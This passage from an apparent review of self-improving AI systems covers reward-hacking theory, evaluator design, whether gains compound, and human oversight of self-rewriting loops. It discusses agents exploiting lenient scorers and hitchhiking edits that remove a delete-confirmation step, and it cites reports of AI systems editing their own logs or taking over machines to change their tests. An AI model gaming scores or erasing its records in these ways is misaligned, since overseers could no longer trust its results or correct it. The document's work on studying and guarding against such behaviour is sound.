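where λ, a number between 0 and 1, says how strongly the score drives the agent. Unmeasured dimensions thus lose the most value relative to their true worth. If effort has diminishing returns, the agent puts too little of it into them, and the overall result is worse than it could have been.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between a program's speed and readability. Both matter equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives the best total, 14.1. If the evaluator measures only speed, with r = w = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80 units on speed and 20 on readability, for a total of 13.4. At λ = 0.9, it spends 99 on speed and 1 on readability, and the total falls to 10.9. The theorem guarantees some loss but doesn't specify its size.

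The result depends heavily on how the agent is assumed to weigh the dimensions, although this assumption isn't one of the four premises. If λ is zero, the agent cares only about true quality and the distortion disappears. The theorem also doesn't apply to an evaluator that measures every dimension, which Wang and Huang accept is possible in formal verification. But even a measured quality can get too much or too little effort if the score gives it the wrong weight. The loss is smaller if effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang also use "reward hacking" broadly, to include ordinary neglect of unmeasured qualities. An evolutionary loop could produce such neglect even if no agent in it deliberately divided its effort, because selection favors candidates that do well on the measured dimensions.

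A fifth premise leads to a second result, about agents that use tools. Each tool can be used well or badly, and so can many pairs of tools, so the number of quality dimensions is at least

N(T) = T + α T(T − 1)/2,

where T is the number of tools and α is the share of pairs that interact. With α = 1, ten tools have 55 dimensions and 100 tools have 5,050. An evaluator that covers five dimensions per tool would measure 91% of them in the first case and 10% in the second. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, coverage shrinks toward zero.

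One objection is that a single test of the final result can cover many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But in their model, the size of the distortion depends on the weights in the score, not on how many numbers the evaluator returns. A single score that rewarded every quality in proportion to its true value would cause no distortion. Their reply therefore shows that such a score is hard to design, but not that it is impossible. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would start to degrade the evaluator itself.

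Earlier theoretical results are more mixed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a substitute score unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. According to the restatement of its results in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), when the set of possible behaviors is large enough, the only unhackable substitutes are trivial or equivalent to the true reward. For a finite set, a useful unhackable substitute always exists under mild conditions. Any evolutionary run tests a finite number of candidates, so hacking is not logically inevitable. But people who write evaluators don't know in advance which candidates the search will produce, and the theorem doesn't help them find an unhackable score without knowing the true reward.

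### Hidden grades and restricted edits

A common remedy is to select candidates using test cases hidden from them. This would have exposed the lookup table. Srikanth and colleagues saw reward hacking decline in AIDE², which selects agents by a private grade. But hidden cases wouldn't have exposed the transaction scheduler, because the evaluator, missing the same check, would have accepted its one-transaction schedules on any workload.

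Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, restrict the edits instead. Their method borrows from regularization, the practice of limiting a model's freedom so that it fits its training data less closely. RRSI evolves the harness around a fixed language model under these rules:

- Each proposal can combine only a limited number of changes, and the limit falls during the run. If it starts at five and ends at one, it is three at the halfway point.
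- Before testing an edit, a language model reads it and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark.
- A candidate's score may fall below the best so far by no more than the variation that the researchers measured when they retested the unchanged starting harness. This stops a series of small losses from adding up.
- A candidate that uses more tokens must earn them. For gains larger than the noise, the relative increase in cost may be at most β₀ + β₁ΔS, where ΔS is the gain in score.
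- Parts of the harness that have brought no gain for several rounds become targets for deletion.

In the most detailed test, researchers evolved a harness on 120 legal tasks, then tried it on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark and on three benchmarks of other professional work. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as the model throughout.

| Version | Tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
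|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| RRSI, with all the rules | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |
| Evolution without the rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Rules on proposals removed | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Rules on acceptance removed | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |

Evolution without the rules gained more than evolution with them on the tasks used in the search, but almost nothing on the other benchmarks. The two harnesses scored almost the same on the 40 held-out legal tasks, so those tasks would not have revealed the difference. Testing on held-out questions from the same benchmark can therefore fail to show that a harness has adapted to that benchmark's style.

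Language models grade much of this professional work, so a harness might score higher by writing in a style they like. But RRSI also gained 4.3 points on unseen engineering problems graded by simulators. Its advantage in coding was smaller, at 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, or nine of 500 tasks. The RRSI harness uses 55% more tokens than the starting one, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation accounts for part of the gain.

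Other projects restrict edits in different ways. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes SkillEvoReg, which hides random parts of an agent's instructions during training tasks and revises them based on the result, so that the agent relies less on particular combinations. *Veritas* (2026) filters edits to a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks. A mechanical check rejects edits that name a task or a benchmark, and the remaining edits are kept only if they make the verifiers agree better with official labels on a separate set of tasks. Only four of 32 rounds produced an edit that passed, and two of those edits added general principles for checking work.

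### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob and colleagues also improve the evaluator, but they do so during the search that the evaluator guides. They named their system after the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. The system takes its search method from the Huxley-Gödel Machine and its self-editing meta agents from hyperagents. Each candidate is a workspace that holds one or more task agents (such as a paper writer), one or more evaluators (such as a paper reviewer), and a meta agent that can edit all of them.

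If the evaluator could change at any time, the search could not compare the scores of an agent graded last week and one graded today. The system therefore divides a run into epochs. During an epoch, a frozen copy of one reviewer grades every paper, while new reviewers evolve without affecting the grades. The grading reviewer can change only at a checkpoint between epochs. The gap between checkpoints doubles each time, so later reviewers stay in place longer.

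To choose the next reviewer, the system uses a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewing, the anchor consists of 100 human-written papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. If a reviewer has judged S of them correctly and F incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F),

which is a cautious estimate of its accuracy. A reviewer with 80 right answers out of 100 gets about 73%. A challenger with nine out of ten has a higher raw accuracy but gets only 64%, because ten answers are weak evidence. The reviewer with the highest cautious estimate wins, and a tie keeps the current one.

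The rule for choosing a winner compares one cautious estimate with another, so between two reviewers that have each judged all 100 papers, a challenger needs a lead of only one correct answer. This is less strict than the rule Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe in a blog post about the system, where they write that a challenger wins only when they are fairly sure it is better.

When a new reviewer takes over, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents, their papers and any scores from ordinary tests, and regrades old work only when the search returns to it. In an experiment that kept the old scores, new reviewers barely changed the ranking of agents. Erasing the scores led to lasting changes, although the strongest lineage usually survived. Because checkpoints become rarer, total regrading never exceeds twice the number of evaluations in the run.

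The system can also turn an old reviewer's mistakes into a test. Language models tend to judge machine-written papers leniently. After each change of reviewer, the system collects the machine-written papers that the old reviewer accepted. It then rewards new reviewers for rejecting those papers and for judging the anchor papers correctly.

### Gains in coding and paper writing

The main baseline uses the same kind of search with fixed evaluators. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, both searches used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with low reasoning for the task agents and high reasoning for the meta agents. The Red Queen system's best coder passed 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks and the baseline's passed 75.0%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, with a different model, the figures were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, and the Red Queen search used fewer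 tokens.

The evolving code reviewer probably did little to select the DeepSWE coder. The search produced its best coder after three changes of reviewer, and until then the reviewers approved nearly every program, whether or not it passed the tests. Only the last of the run's eight reviewers usefully separated good programs from bad ones, and even it accepted just 35% of the passing programs and 21% of the failing ones. Improving the reviewer more likely helped by also improving the coder, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that both used.

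The gains in paper writing were larger. Four AI reviewers judged 100 papers from each system's writer. With about the same number of search tokens, the average acceptance rate was 38.8% for the Red Queen writer and 21.8% for the baseline writer. A longer search raised the Red Queen writer's rate to 40.5%. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system itself, but without that reviewer the writer from the longer search still led the baseline, 43.7% to 25.7%.

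These figures measure success with learned judges, which are near the bottom of the verification hierarchy. The four reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same writer's papers, so at least some are poor judges of quality. No human reviewer saw the papers. The reviewer trained to reject machine-written papers accepts 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of machine-written ones. Iacob and colleagues present this as equal treatment, but equal rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The training also lowered the reviewer's accuracy on human-written papers from 84% to 80%.

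A smaller experiment used no AI judges. The agents wrote reward functions that taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the search made the test harder by putting growing obstacles in the robot's path. The researchers then had the resulting agents write reward functions for jumping, a task the search had never used. All five searches with obstacles led to robots that jumped, compared with three of five without them, and the average score was 19% higher with obstacles.

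### A mixed result on proofs

For olympiad mathematics, the search evolved both agents that write proofs and a grader that scores them. Three AI graders then marked proofs of 20 held-out problems.

| Proof writer | Average score (0 to 7) | Proofs with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Built by people (IMO25) | 4.07 | 55.0% |
| Evolved with a fixed grader | 3.73 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, similar search cost | 3.73 | 45.0% |
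| Red Queen, longer search | 4.33 | 48.3% |

The Red Queen system did no better than the baseline at first. Its longer search reached the highest average score, but mostly through nearly complete proofs, and the system built by people still earned full marks more often. The lead in average score also depends on the Red Queen system's own grader. Under the other two graders, its best writer averaged 4.03 and IMO25 averaged 4.08. With standard errors of about 0.4, none of these averages differs clearly from the others.

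### The limit set by the anchor

The anchor keeps the evaluator from drifting, but it also limits how far the evaluator can improve. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the system compares evaluators on all N anchor examples, it can replace the evaluator at most N times, because each replacement must get at least one more answer right. An evaluator that starts with 80 correct answers out of 100 can have at most 20 successors. Once an evaluator gets all 100 right, no challenger can beat it on the anchor alone, even if the challenger is better overall. In practice the comparison often relies on estimated scores, and if these are off by up to two points, a replacement can be as much as four points worse than the evaluator it replaces.

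The researchers hope to get past this limit by adding goals, such as rejecting machine-written papers, and using the anchor only as a safeguard. Each new goal needs its own justification, because the anchor can't be used to tell whether the goal makes the reviewer better or only stricter. By the standards of Chen and colleagues, a loop with a fixed anchor is still bounded self-refinement. They warn that even a loop with honest and reliable scores can keep optimizing for a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. They call this frame lock-in, and detecting it requires a judgment from outside the loop.

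## Whether the gains compound

A loop with a reliable evaluator can keep finding improvements and still slow down. Each improvement may make the improver better, which makes the next gain larger, but it also leaves fewer improvements to find, and those are usually harder. Gains grow from round to round only if the first effect outweighs the second. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, gives the same condition and lists longer development cycles among the obstacles.

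### A simple model

Let g be the first gain, and suppose every later gain is r times the one before. After n rounds the total is

G(n) = g (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = g (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r),

where the last form holds for any r except 1. The ratio r is the product of two numbers, a and d. The first, a, compares the new improver with the old one on the same problems. The second, d, compares what one improver gains from the remaining problems with what it gained from the earlier ones. If the improver gets 20% better each round (a = 1.2) and the remaining problems yield 25% less (d = 0.75), then r = 0.9 and the gains shrink. If the problems yield only 10% less, r = 1.08 and the gains grow.

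The table shows the total gain when the first round makes research 10% faster. All figures are percentages of the starting speed.

| r | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 | 11,639 | none |

With r below 1, the total gain can't exceed g / (1 − r). At r = 0.9, the system improves in every round but never exceeds twice its original speed. After five rounds, it is hard to distinguish from a system at r = 1.1, because noisy scores could easily hide the difference between total gains of 41% and 61%.

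Progress can also speed up for a while when r is below 1. Suppose each gain is 0.9 times the last, but each round takes only 0.8 times as long. The gain per month then rises by 12.5% each round, although the total still can't pass 100%. A lab could therefore see progress speed up in a loop that is approaching its limit. Gains can also shrink because of the scale used to measure them. On a test with a top score of 100%, they have to shrink near the top even if the underlying ability is growing faster than before.

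### What one faster kernel can save

AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels 1.23 times as fast, which shortened training by 1%. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that further work on that kernel could save. If a part takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the new running time is

(1 − p) + p / s

of the old one. A saving of 1% means that p (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so p is about 0.053. The kernel took about 5% of the run, and removing its cost entirely would save about 5%.

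A second 1.23-fold speedup of the same kernel would save 0.8% of the original time, and a third would save 0.7%. Each saving is 1/1.23, or 0.81, times the previous one, and their total approaches the same 5.3%. Repeated work on one part of a system therefore follows the model with r = 0.81, even when every round achieves the same speedup as the first.

The calculation assumes that the whole 1% came from this kernel, that the rest of the training run stayed the same, and that the chips did no other useful work while the kernel ran. It also assumes that "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed. If it means 23% less time, the kernel's share was 4.3%. The rounding of the 1% figure matters more, since a true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between 3% and 8%.

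A 1% saving also does little for the improver. If Google spent all the freed time on more search, and the results grew in proportion, *a* would be 1.01. The gains would then shrink if the remaining problems yielded 2% less per round.

### Seven rewrites and an undecided test

AIDE² is one of the few systems with a published record of gains over many rounds. Its main run accepted seven rewrites, five of them in the first half, which looks like a slowdown.

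Some slowdown is expected even if difficulty never changes, because each new agent has to beat a higher record. If the rewrites didn't build on one another, and every agent's grade were an independent draw from the same distribution, the k-th agent would have a 1/k chance of beating all the earlier ones. On average, 99 rewrites would then set about four records, two of them after step 10. The main run set seven, five of them after step 10, which suggests that later rewrites benefited from earlier ones. But the two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites, and the average over all three is 4.3, close to what independent draws would give. The number and timing of accepted rewrites are therefore weak evidence even for ordinary accumulation. They don't count against it either, because they don't measure how large each gain was.

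The spacing can't show whether the improver got better, because the same agent, AIDE_human, wrote every rewrite in these runs. At most, it shows how quickly the opportunities ran out. Srikanth and colleagues hypothesize that, for returns to accelerate, the discovered agents must run the loop better than the agent that discovered them, which is similar to the condition in the model.

Their ignition test compared AIDE₄₇ with AIDE_human in that role but did not settle the question. The average final grade was about 0.78 with either agent in charge. The main run, which also had about 50 steps left after it accepted AIDE₄₇, ended at the same level. These similar results are consistent with a limit on what changes to the harness can achieve with one fixed model, but with so few runs they could also be a coincidence.

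The most interesting difference was that the search leveled off in half as many steps when AIDE₄₇ ran it. If more runs confirmed this, the evolved agent would save a good deal of money, because testing is the main expense. But noise affects both each agent's own search and the grading of its results, and an agent accepted by mistake becomes the starting point for every later rewrite.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), whose survey has the same title as Chen and colleagues', conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. But they find that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

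### Google's two accounts

Large AI companies run a much bigger kind of loop, in which models help build their successors. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

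The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in a *Financial Times* interview published on November 29. He called self-improvement a significant factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems now help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this loop runs by itself.

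Both accounts could be true. AI can supply a large share of progress without changing the overall rate. If the remaining problems get harder every year, people alone would make slower progress, and help from AI might only make up the difference. In the model, a and d would then roughly cancel, and r would be close to 1. The two accounts may also use different definitions. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any AI feedback on improving a model, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process.

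The lab attributed Argon's score to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement for gains in the same family of models, so the two accounts remain in some tension. The October report is the better evidence on whether progress has accelerated, because it addresses that question directly and compares results with a trend, although the index is Google's own. The interview came later and may reflect newer work, but the coverage includes no measurement of acceleration. Faisal notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but these models make different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of releases is weak evidence of how fast the best model is improving.

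Long Yue's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* is a Chinese-language account of a podcast interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In it, Pichai says that Google's engineers shipped 30% more code within four weeks of Argon's arrival and had to undo about a third fewer changes. He still placed the company in a transitional stage, with agents and researchers working together, far from an autonomous end state. More and better code helps research only to the extent that coding was limiting it.

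### OpenAI's self-improvement index

In July 2026, OpenAI published scores on what it calls a recursive self-improvement (RSI) index. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes the tasks, which OpenAI based on its own research. Models debug research systems, optimize kernels and training recipes, run machine-learning experiments and improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's strongest model, scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

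OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. Huxiu therefore warns against reading 57.9% as the share of tasks solved or the fraction of the way to recursive self-improvement. We also can't infer from a gain of 16.2 points how much faster research became. If the tasks that models still fail are the ones that limit the pace of research, the index could rise a lot while research speeds up very little. The index doesn't test for compounding either. That would require a second round to see whether the improved model is better than its predecessor at making further improvements.

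OpenAI's best-known example from the same launch has that gap. A researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request, and Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna. Post-training shapes a model's skills and behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had to adapt it and run the job. Liu estimated that this would have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. The saving was useful, but Luna is weaker than Sol and ranks below it on the index, so the work did not produce a better improver.

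The company also reported that, over six months, the share of computing power that went to internal coding models grew a hundredfold and the number of tokens its agents used grew about 22-fold. These are inputs to research, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI accepts they don't directly measure progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no model in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

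Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* gives models open-ended research problems with fixed limits on computing power and time, and grades the one result each model submits. The fixed limits make it easier to compare models as researchers. Like OpenAI's index, it grades research results but does not track their use in another round of research.

### Why gains might shrink

People who doubt that the gains will compound often point first to the limits on experiments. An AI system may be able to write a thousand ideas for better training in an hour, but testing them requires chips. Vals AI writes that computing power and how efficiently a system uses it ultimately limit the number of experiments. Chips are already scarce. Pichai said that every company now wants twice the computing power it had planned for, and that customers would find it extremely difficult to secure capacity for 2027.

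Testing also takes time. AIDE² graded 100 agents in eight days, or about one every two hours, because its tasks are small and its agents run on a cheap model. A leading company can take months to test a change to how it trains its largest model. Amdahl's law applies here too. If testing takes 90% of a round and writing proposals takes 10%, an improver that writes them instantly shortens the round by only 10%.

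The economic argument comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results in several industries. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Spread over about 20 doublings, each one took roughly 15% more researchers than the last. Srikanth and colleagues cite this work as a reason for building AIDE², in the hope that self-improvement can counter the trend.

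If AI research got harder at the same rate as chip design did, each doubling of AI's efficiency would have to increase effective research effort by more than roughly 15% for progress to speed up. That may be easy to achieve, since a system twice as efficient could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas therefore doesn't rule out acceleration by itself. The case against acceleration is much stronger when the limits on experiments are included, because twice as many AI researchers won't do twice as much useful research if they share the same chips for their tests. AI research could also get harder faster than chip design did.

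Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how companies train language models, calls the likely outcome "lossy self-improvement". He expects models to become central to building the next models, but with friction reducing every gain, so that progress continues without runaway growth. In the model, friction lowers a. If a new improver could be 20% better but the company loses half of that advantage to delays, coordination and scarce chips, a falls from 1.2 to 1.1. With d = 0.87, r drops from 1.04 to 0.96, and gains that would have grown without limit begin to shrink. Even losses that aren't large can have this effect, but only if they last. Better tools for running experiments could reduce some of the friction, while a shortage of chips would be harder to remove.

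John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. In his view, attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have so far brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

### Why they might grow

One reply is that a loop can widen its own search instead of working on the same shrinking set of problems. In the simple model, each wider space raises d again. For example, a new formulation of the uncertainty inequality improved the bound far more than searching within the old one did, but people wrote the new formulation. Hyperagents added features such as memory to their own editing procedure, and these helped on a new task. Nobody has yet shown that a loop can keep widening its search fast enough to replace the opportunities it uses up.

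A second reply is that the underlying models keep improving. A harness that has stopped gaining with one model may gain again with the next, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did when its researchers gave it a newer version of Claude. Pichai argues that the quality of today's best model limits the next generation, since companies now use models to develop their successors. But gains from the harness and the model don't simply add up. AIDE₈₅ didn't clearly improve the stronger Claude Fable 5's results in Kaggle competitions, perhaps because a stronger model needs less help from its harness. And if people produced most of the model's improvement, that progress, though real, wouldn't be evidence that the loop compounds.

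Many small gains can also add up to a large one. Seventy improvements of 1%, multiplied together, double the speed of a system. The improvements have to come from different places, since perfecting the kernel AlphaEvolve optimized would save only about 5%. But a company like Google has a very large number of programs to improve. For the gains to compound, the savings also have to make later improvements easier to find.

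Amdahl's law provides the strongest reason to take acceleration seriously. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning it could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. If, as a simplification, this was 26% of the working time, Claude did it instantly, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. At a share of 50% it would be twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the speedup comes as the share approaches 100%, so a small effect today is weak evidence against a large one later. In the Associated Press story, Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, similarly expects research to get faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much more quickly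 than people do.

Automating the first quarter of AI research wouldn't show that the last tenth can be automated. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, note that some observers take AI's growing role in the leading companies as evidence that fully automated research is on the way. But even a model that did all the thinking would have to wait for training runs to finish. If those take a fifth of the total time and can't be shortened, research can never be more than five times as fast. The heads and chief scientists of several of the companies signed a statement, reprinted in a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, saying that they could be close to automating AI research but that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress".

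## Human oversight of loops that rewrite AI systems

A loop can change an AI system faster than people can check the changes, even when its gains are shrinking. To oversee such a loop, people need to know what each lasting change did to the system, why the loop kept it, and what side effects it had.

Suppose an agent that manages files on a company's computers rewrites its own harness. One rewrite adds a better search tool and also removes the step in which the agent asks before deleting a file. The tool raises the test score by three points. Removing the step doesn't lower the score, because none of the tests involves a file that anyone would miss. The loop keeps both edits, and every later version inherits them. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, because a useless or even harmful gene can spread by sitting next to a useful one. The log records the three-point gain but not which edit produced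 it, and a reviewer who reads only the latest rewrite won't see the earlier deletion.

### Reading and reversing a lineage

The 121 runs in EvoTrace produced about 88 programs each. A reviewer who spent five minutes on every program would need more than seven hours per run. But the winning program's lineage had a median of six steps on the mathematical tasks, which would take half an hour to read at that pace.

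A lineage doesn't always show where an edit came from. In Yang and colleagues' SelfSearch run with OpenAI's models, both lineages had added the same seven features after seven rounds, probably because each had copied some from the other's records. If one of those features had been harmful, removing it from the lineage where it first appeared would have left a copy in the other.

Most of these systems store every version as code, usually with a score, which gives overseers a large advantage. Reviewers can compare two versions line by line and run either of them again. If the newest version deletes files without asking, they can find the step responsible by bisection. They test the version halfway along the lineage, then the midpoint of the half in which the change must have happened, and so on. In a lineage of 15 steps, like AlphaEvolve's on the matrix problem, this takes at most four tests.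 Bisection works if the behavior appeared once and persisted, and it requires repeated runs if the behavior is partly random. Someone also has to notice the behavior first. When a loop changes weights instead of code, reviewers can still test old versions, but they learn little from comparing two lists of billions of numbers.

A change gets harder to reverse as later edits build on it. If step 6 of 15 caused a problem, the loop wrote and scored nine later edits with step 6 in place. Going back to step 5 loses all nine, and removing only step 6 means testing them again. Restoring old code also doesn't undo actions an agent has already taken elsewhere, such as sending a message.

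### Values that changed what agents built

A score leaves many choices to the agent, such as whether to replace an algorithm or only tune it. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested whether a short statement of values affects those choices. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 refined a program sequentially, without an archive, over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. In each session it read its notes, made one change, tested it and saved the result.

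In four of the six conditions, the agent also read a list of values at the start of every session. The lists were based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, in which openness to change is the opposite of conservation, and self-enhancement is the opposite of self-transcendence, or concern for the welfare of others. In one control condition, the agent instead read a sentence saying it had no values, and in the other it read unrelated text about as long as the lists. The agent did each of six tasks ten times in each condition, for a total of 360 runs.

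The table compares the final programs with those of the no-values group on held-out tests. Each figure is the chance that a run with the given text beat a no-values run, minus the chance that it lost. A figure of +1 would mean runs with that text always won.

| Task | Openness | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder contest problem | +0.60 | −0.64 | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.12 |
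| Circle packing | +0.60 | −0.24 | +0.12 | +0.56 | −0.26 |
| Matching product records | +0.28 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.64 | +0.26 |
| Game 2048 | −0.10 | −0.46 | +0.20 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| Finding equations | +0.50 | +0.34 | +0.12 | +0.36 | +0.28 |
| A version of Tetris | +0.38 | −0.14 | +0.30 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| All tasks | +0.38 | −0.27 | +0.08 | −0.16 | −0.06 |

Across all tasks, openness did significantly better than no values, winning about 69% of comparisons. Conservation and self-transcendence did significantly worse. On the contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run. The programs also differed in size, complexity and approach.

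The results for single tasks are less reliable. Six of the 30 comparisons were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. One of the six was for the unrelated text. The figures also leave out how much a group won by, since they show only how often it won.

The openness list included the instruction to "prefer the bold transformation" to a safe small change, which is as much advice about searching as a value. In EvoTrace, too, new methods were more likely to raise the score than tuned numbers. Whether the instruction counts as advice or a value, a few lines of text led agents with the same model, evaluator and safety rules to build different programs. An overseer who checked only the evaluator would miss that influence. Reading the text wouldn't be enough to predict its effect, since self-transcendence helped with circle packing and hurt badly in 2048.

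When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their own values, the best groups got worse and the worst got better, so the differences between groups shrank. Designers who want an instruction to keep its effect may therefore have to prevent the agent from changing it. In the main runs, the framework restored both the values and the safety rules before every session, so these runs don't show whether agents would have kept the rules. Scores and code measurements also don't show whether any of the values made an agent more honest.

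### Isolation and protected settings

SelfSearch runs its agents in containers without network access, which keeps them from looking up answers online or damaging other machines. Isolation doesn't control how an edited agent will behave once someone uses it outside the container. Some work also needs a connection. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system that searches for solutions to open problems and can rewrite parts of itself. Most of its agents work offline, but the one that chooses problems needs the web to check that nobody has already solved them.

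SelfSearch keeps its spending limits and records outside the code that an agent can edit, so the agent can't raise its performance by giving itself a bigger budget, and it can't rewrite the records. Piper (2026) writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that current AI systems sometimes edit their own logs, or take control of the computers they run on to change their tests. The Infinity Machine has a similar protected part, the kernel, which records every tool call itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

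Protecting settings doesn't involve judging the edits, so it didn't stop one of SelfSearch's DeepSeek lineages from getting worse at multilingual programming tasks.

### A gate for self-modification

The Infinity Machine does judge its edits. Ganesan, an independent researcher, divided the system into the kernel, which holds the scorers, the private tests, the archive and the budget, and a "genome", which holds the prompts, tools, skills and editing procedure. An agent can change only the genome, and each change has to go through these steps:

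- The agent proposes one limited edit and states its evidence, the cause of the problem and which tasks the edit should fix.
- The kernel checks that the edit touches at most 12 files, all of them in the genome.
- It tests the edited system on the tasks used for development and on held-out tasks. Neither score, on a scale from 0 to 1, may fall by more than 0.03, and the cost may be at most 1.5 times that of the current version.
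- If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it.
- The kernel compares the predicted fixes with the results, and uses an agent less often if its predictions keep failing.

The archive keeps the genome's full history, so the operator can return to any earlier version. The stated reasons also help a reviewer notice when a tool fixes tasks nobody expected it to fix, which deserves a closer look.

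However, the limits apply to each edit separately. If the kernel compares each edit only with the version before it, ten edits could each lose just under 0.03 and together lose almost 0.3. Five edits that each multiply the cost by 1.5 would together multiply it by more than seven. RRSI avoids this gradual loss of quality by comparing scores with the best so far. Similarly, the review of large gains would probably catch an exploit like the scheduler that skipped 99 of every 100 transactions, but not the one that skipped a few and gained 13%.

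The gate has also had very little use. Ganesan reports that the system tried once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the gate rejected it because of its cost. This shows the cost rule working, but not whether the gate would stop harmful edits. In the separate search for solutions, agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round.

Ganesan also tried to automate the approval of agent-written evaluators, which normally requires a person. In three autonomous runs, the kernel instead tested the evaluator on cases with known answers, another agent tried to fool it, and a further agent, which never saw the evaluator, checked the final result. These checks caught a task that relied on an outdated record but missed a score that made worse solutions look better, possibly because separate checkers can all calculate the same number correctly without checking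 whether higher is better.

The kernel was off limits to the agents, but Ganesan fixed bugs in it and wrote search strategies by hand. None of these changes went through the gate, though Ganesan calls them decisive for several of the results.

### What human approval costs

A person might well have noticed a misleading score. The simplest rule would be to have people approve every change. A statement that scientists agreed on in Beijing comes close to this, saying that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. How strict the statement's rule is depends on whether starting a run counts as approving every edit it produces.

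Approving only the lasting changes delays the search much less than approving every candidate. The main run of AIDE² graded 100 agents in eight days but accepted only seven rewrites. If the search had waited a day for someone to review each of the seven, it would have taken 15 days. A research project can accept that delay, but a company in a race might not. This approval also doesn't cover the rejected candidates, which ran before the system discarded them and could have done damage. A reviewer who sees a higher score and a plausible edit can still miss a line that removes a safety check.

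### Thresholds at the large companies

The leading AI companies have written policies on when AI research done by AI becomes dangerous. The policies set thresholds for a model's capabilities or how much it speeds up research, and specify what the company must do at each threshold.

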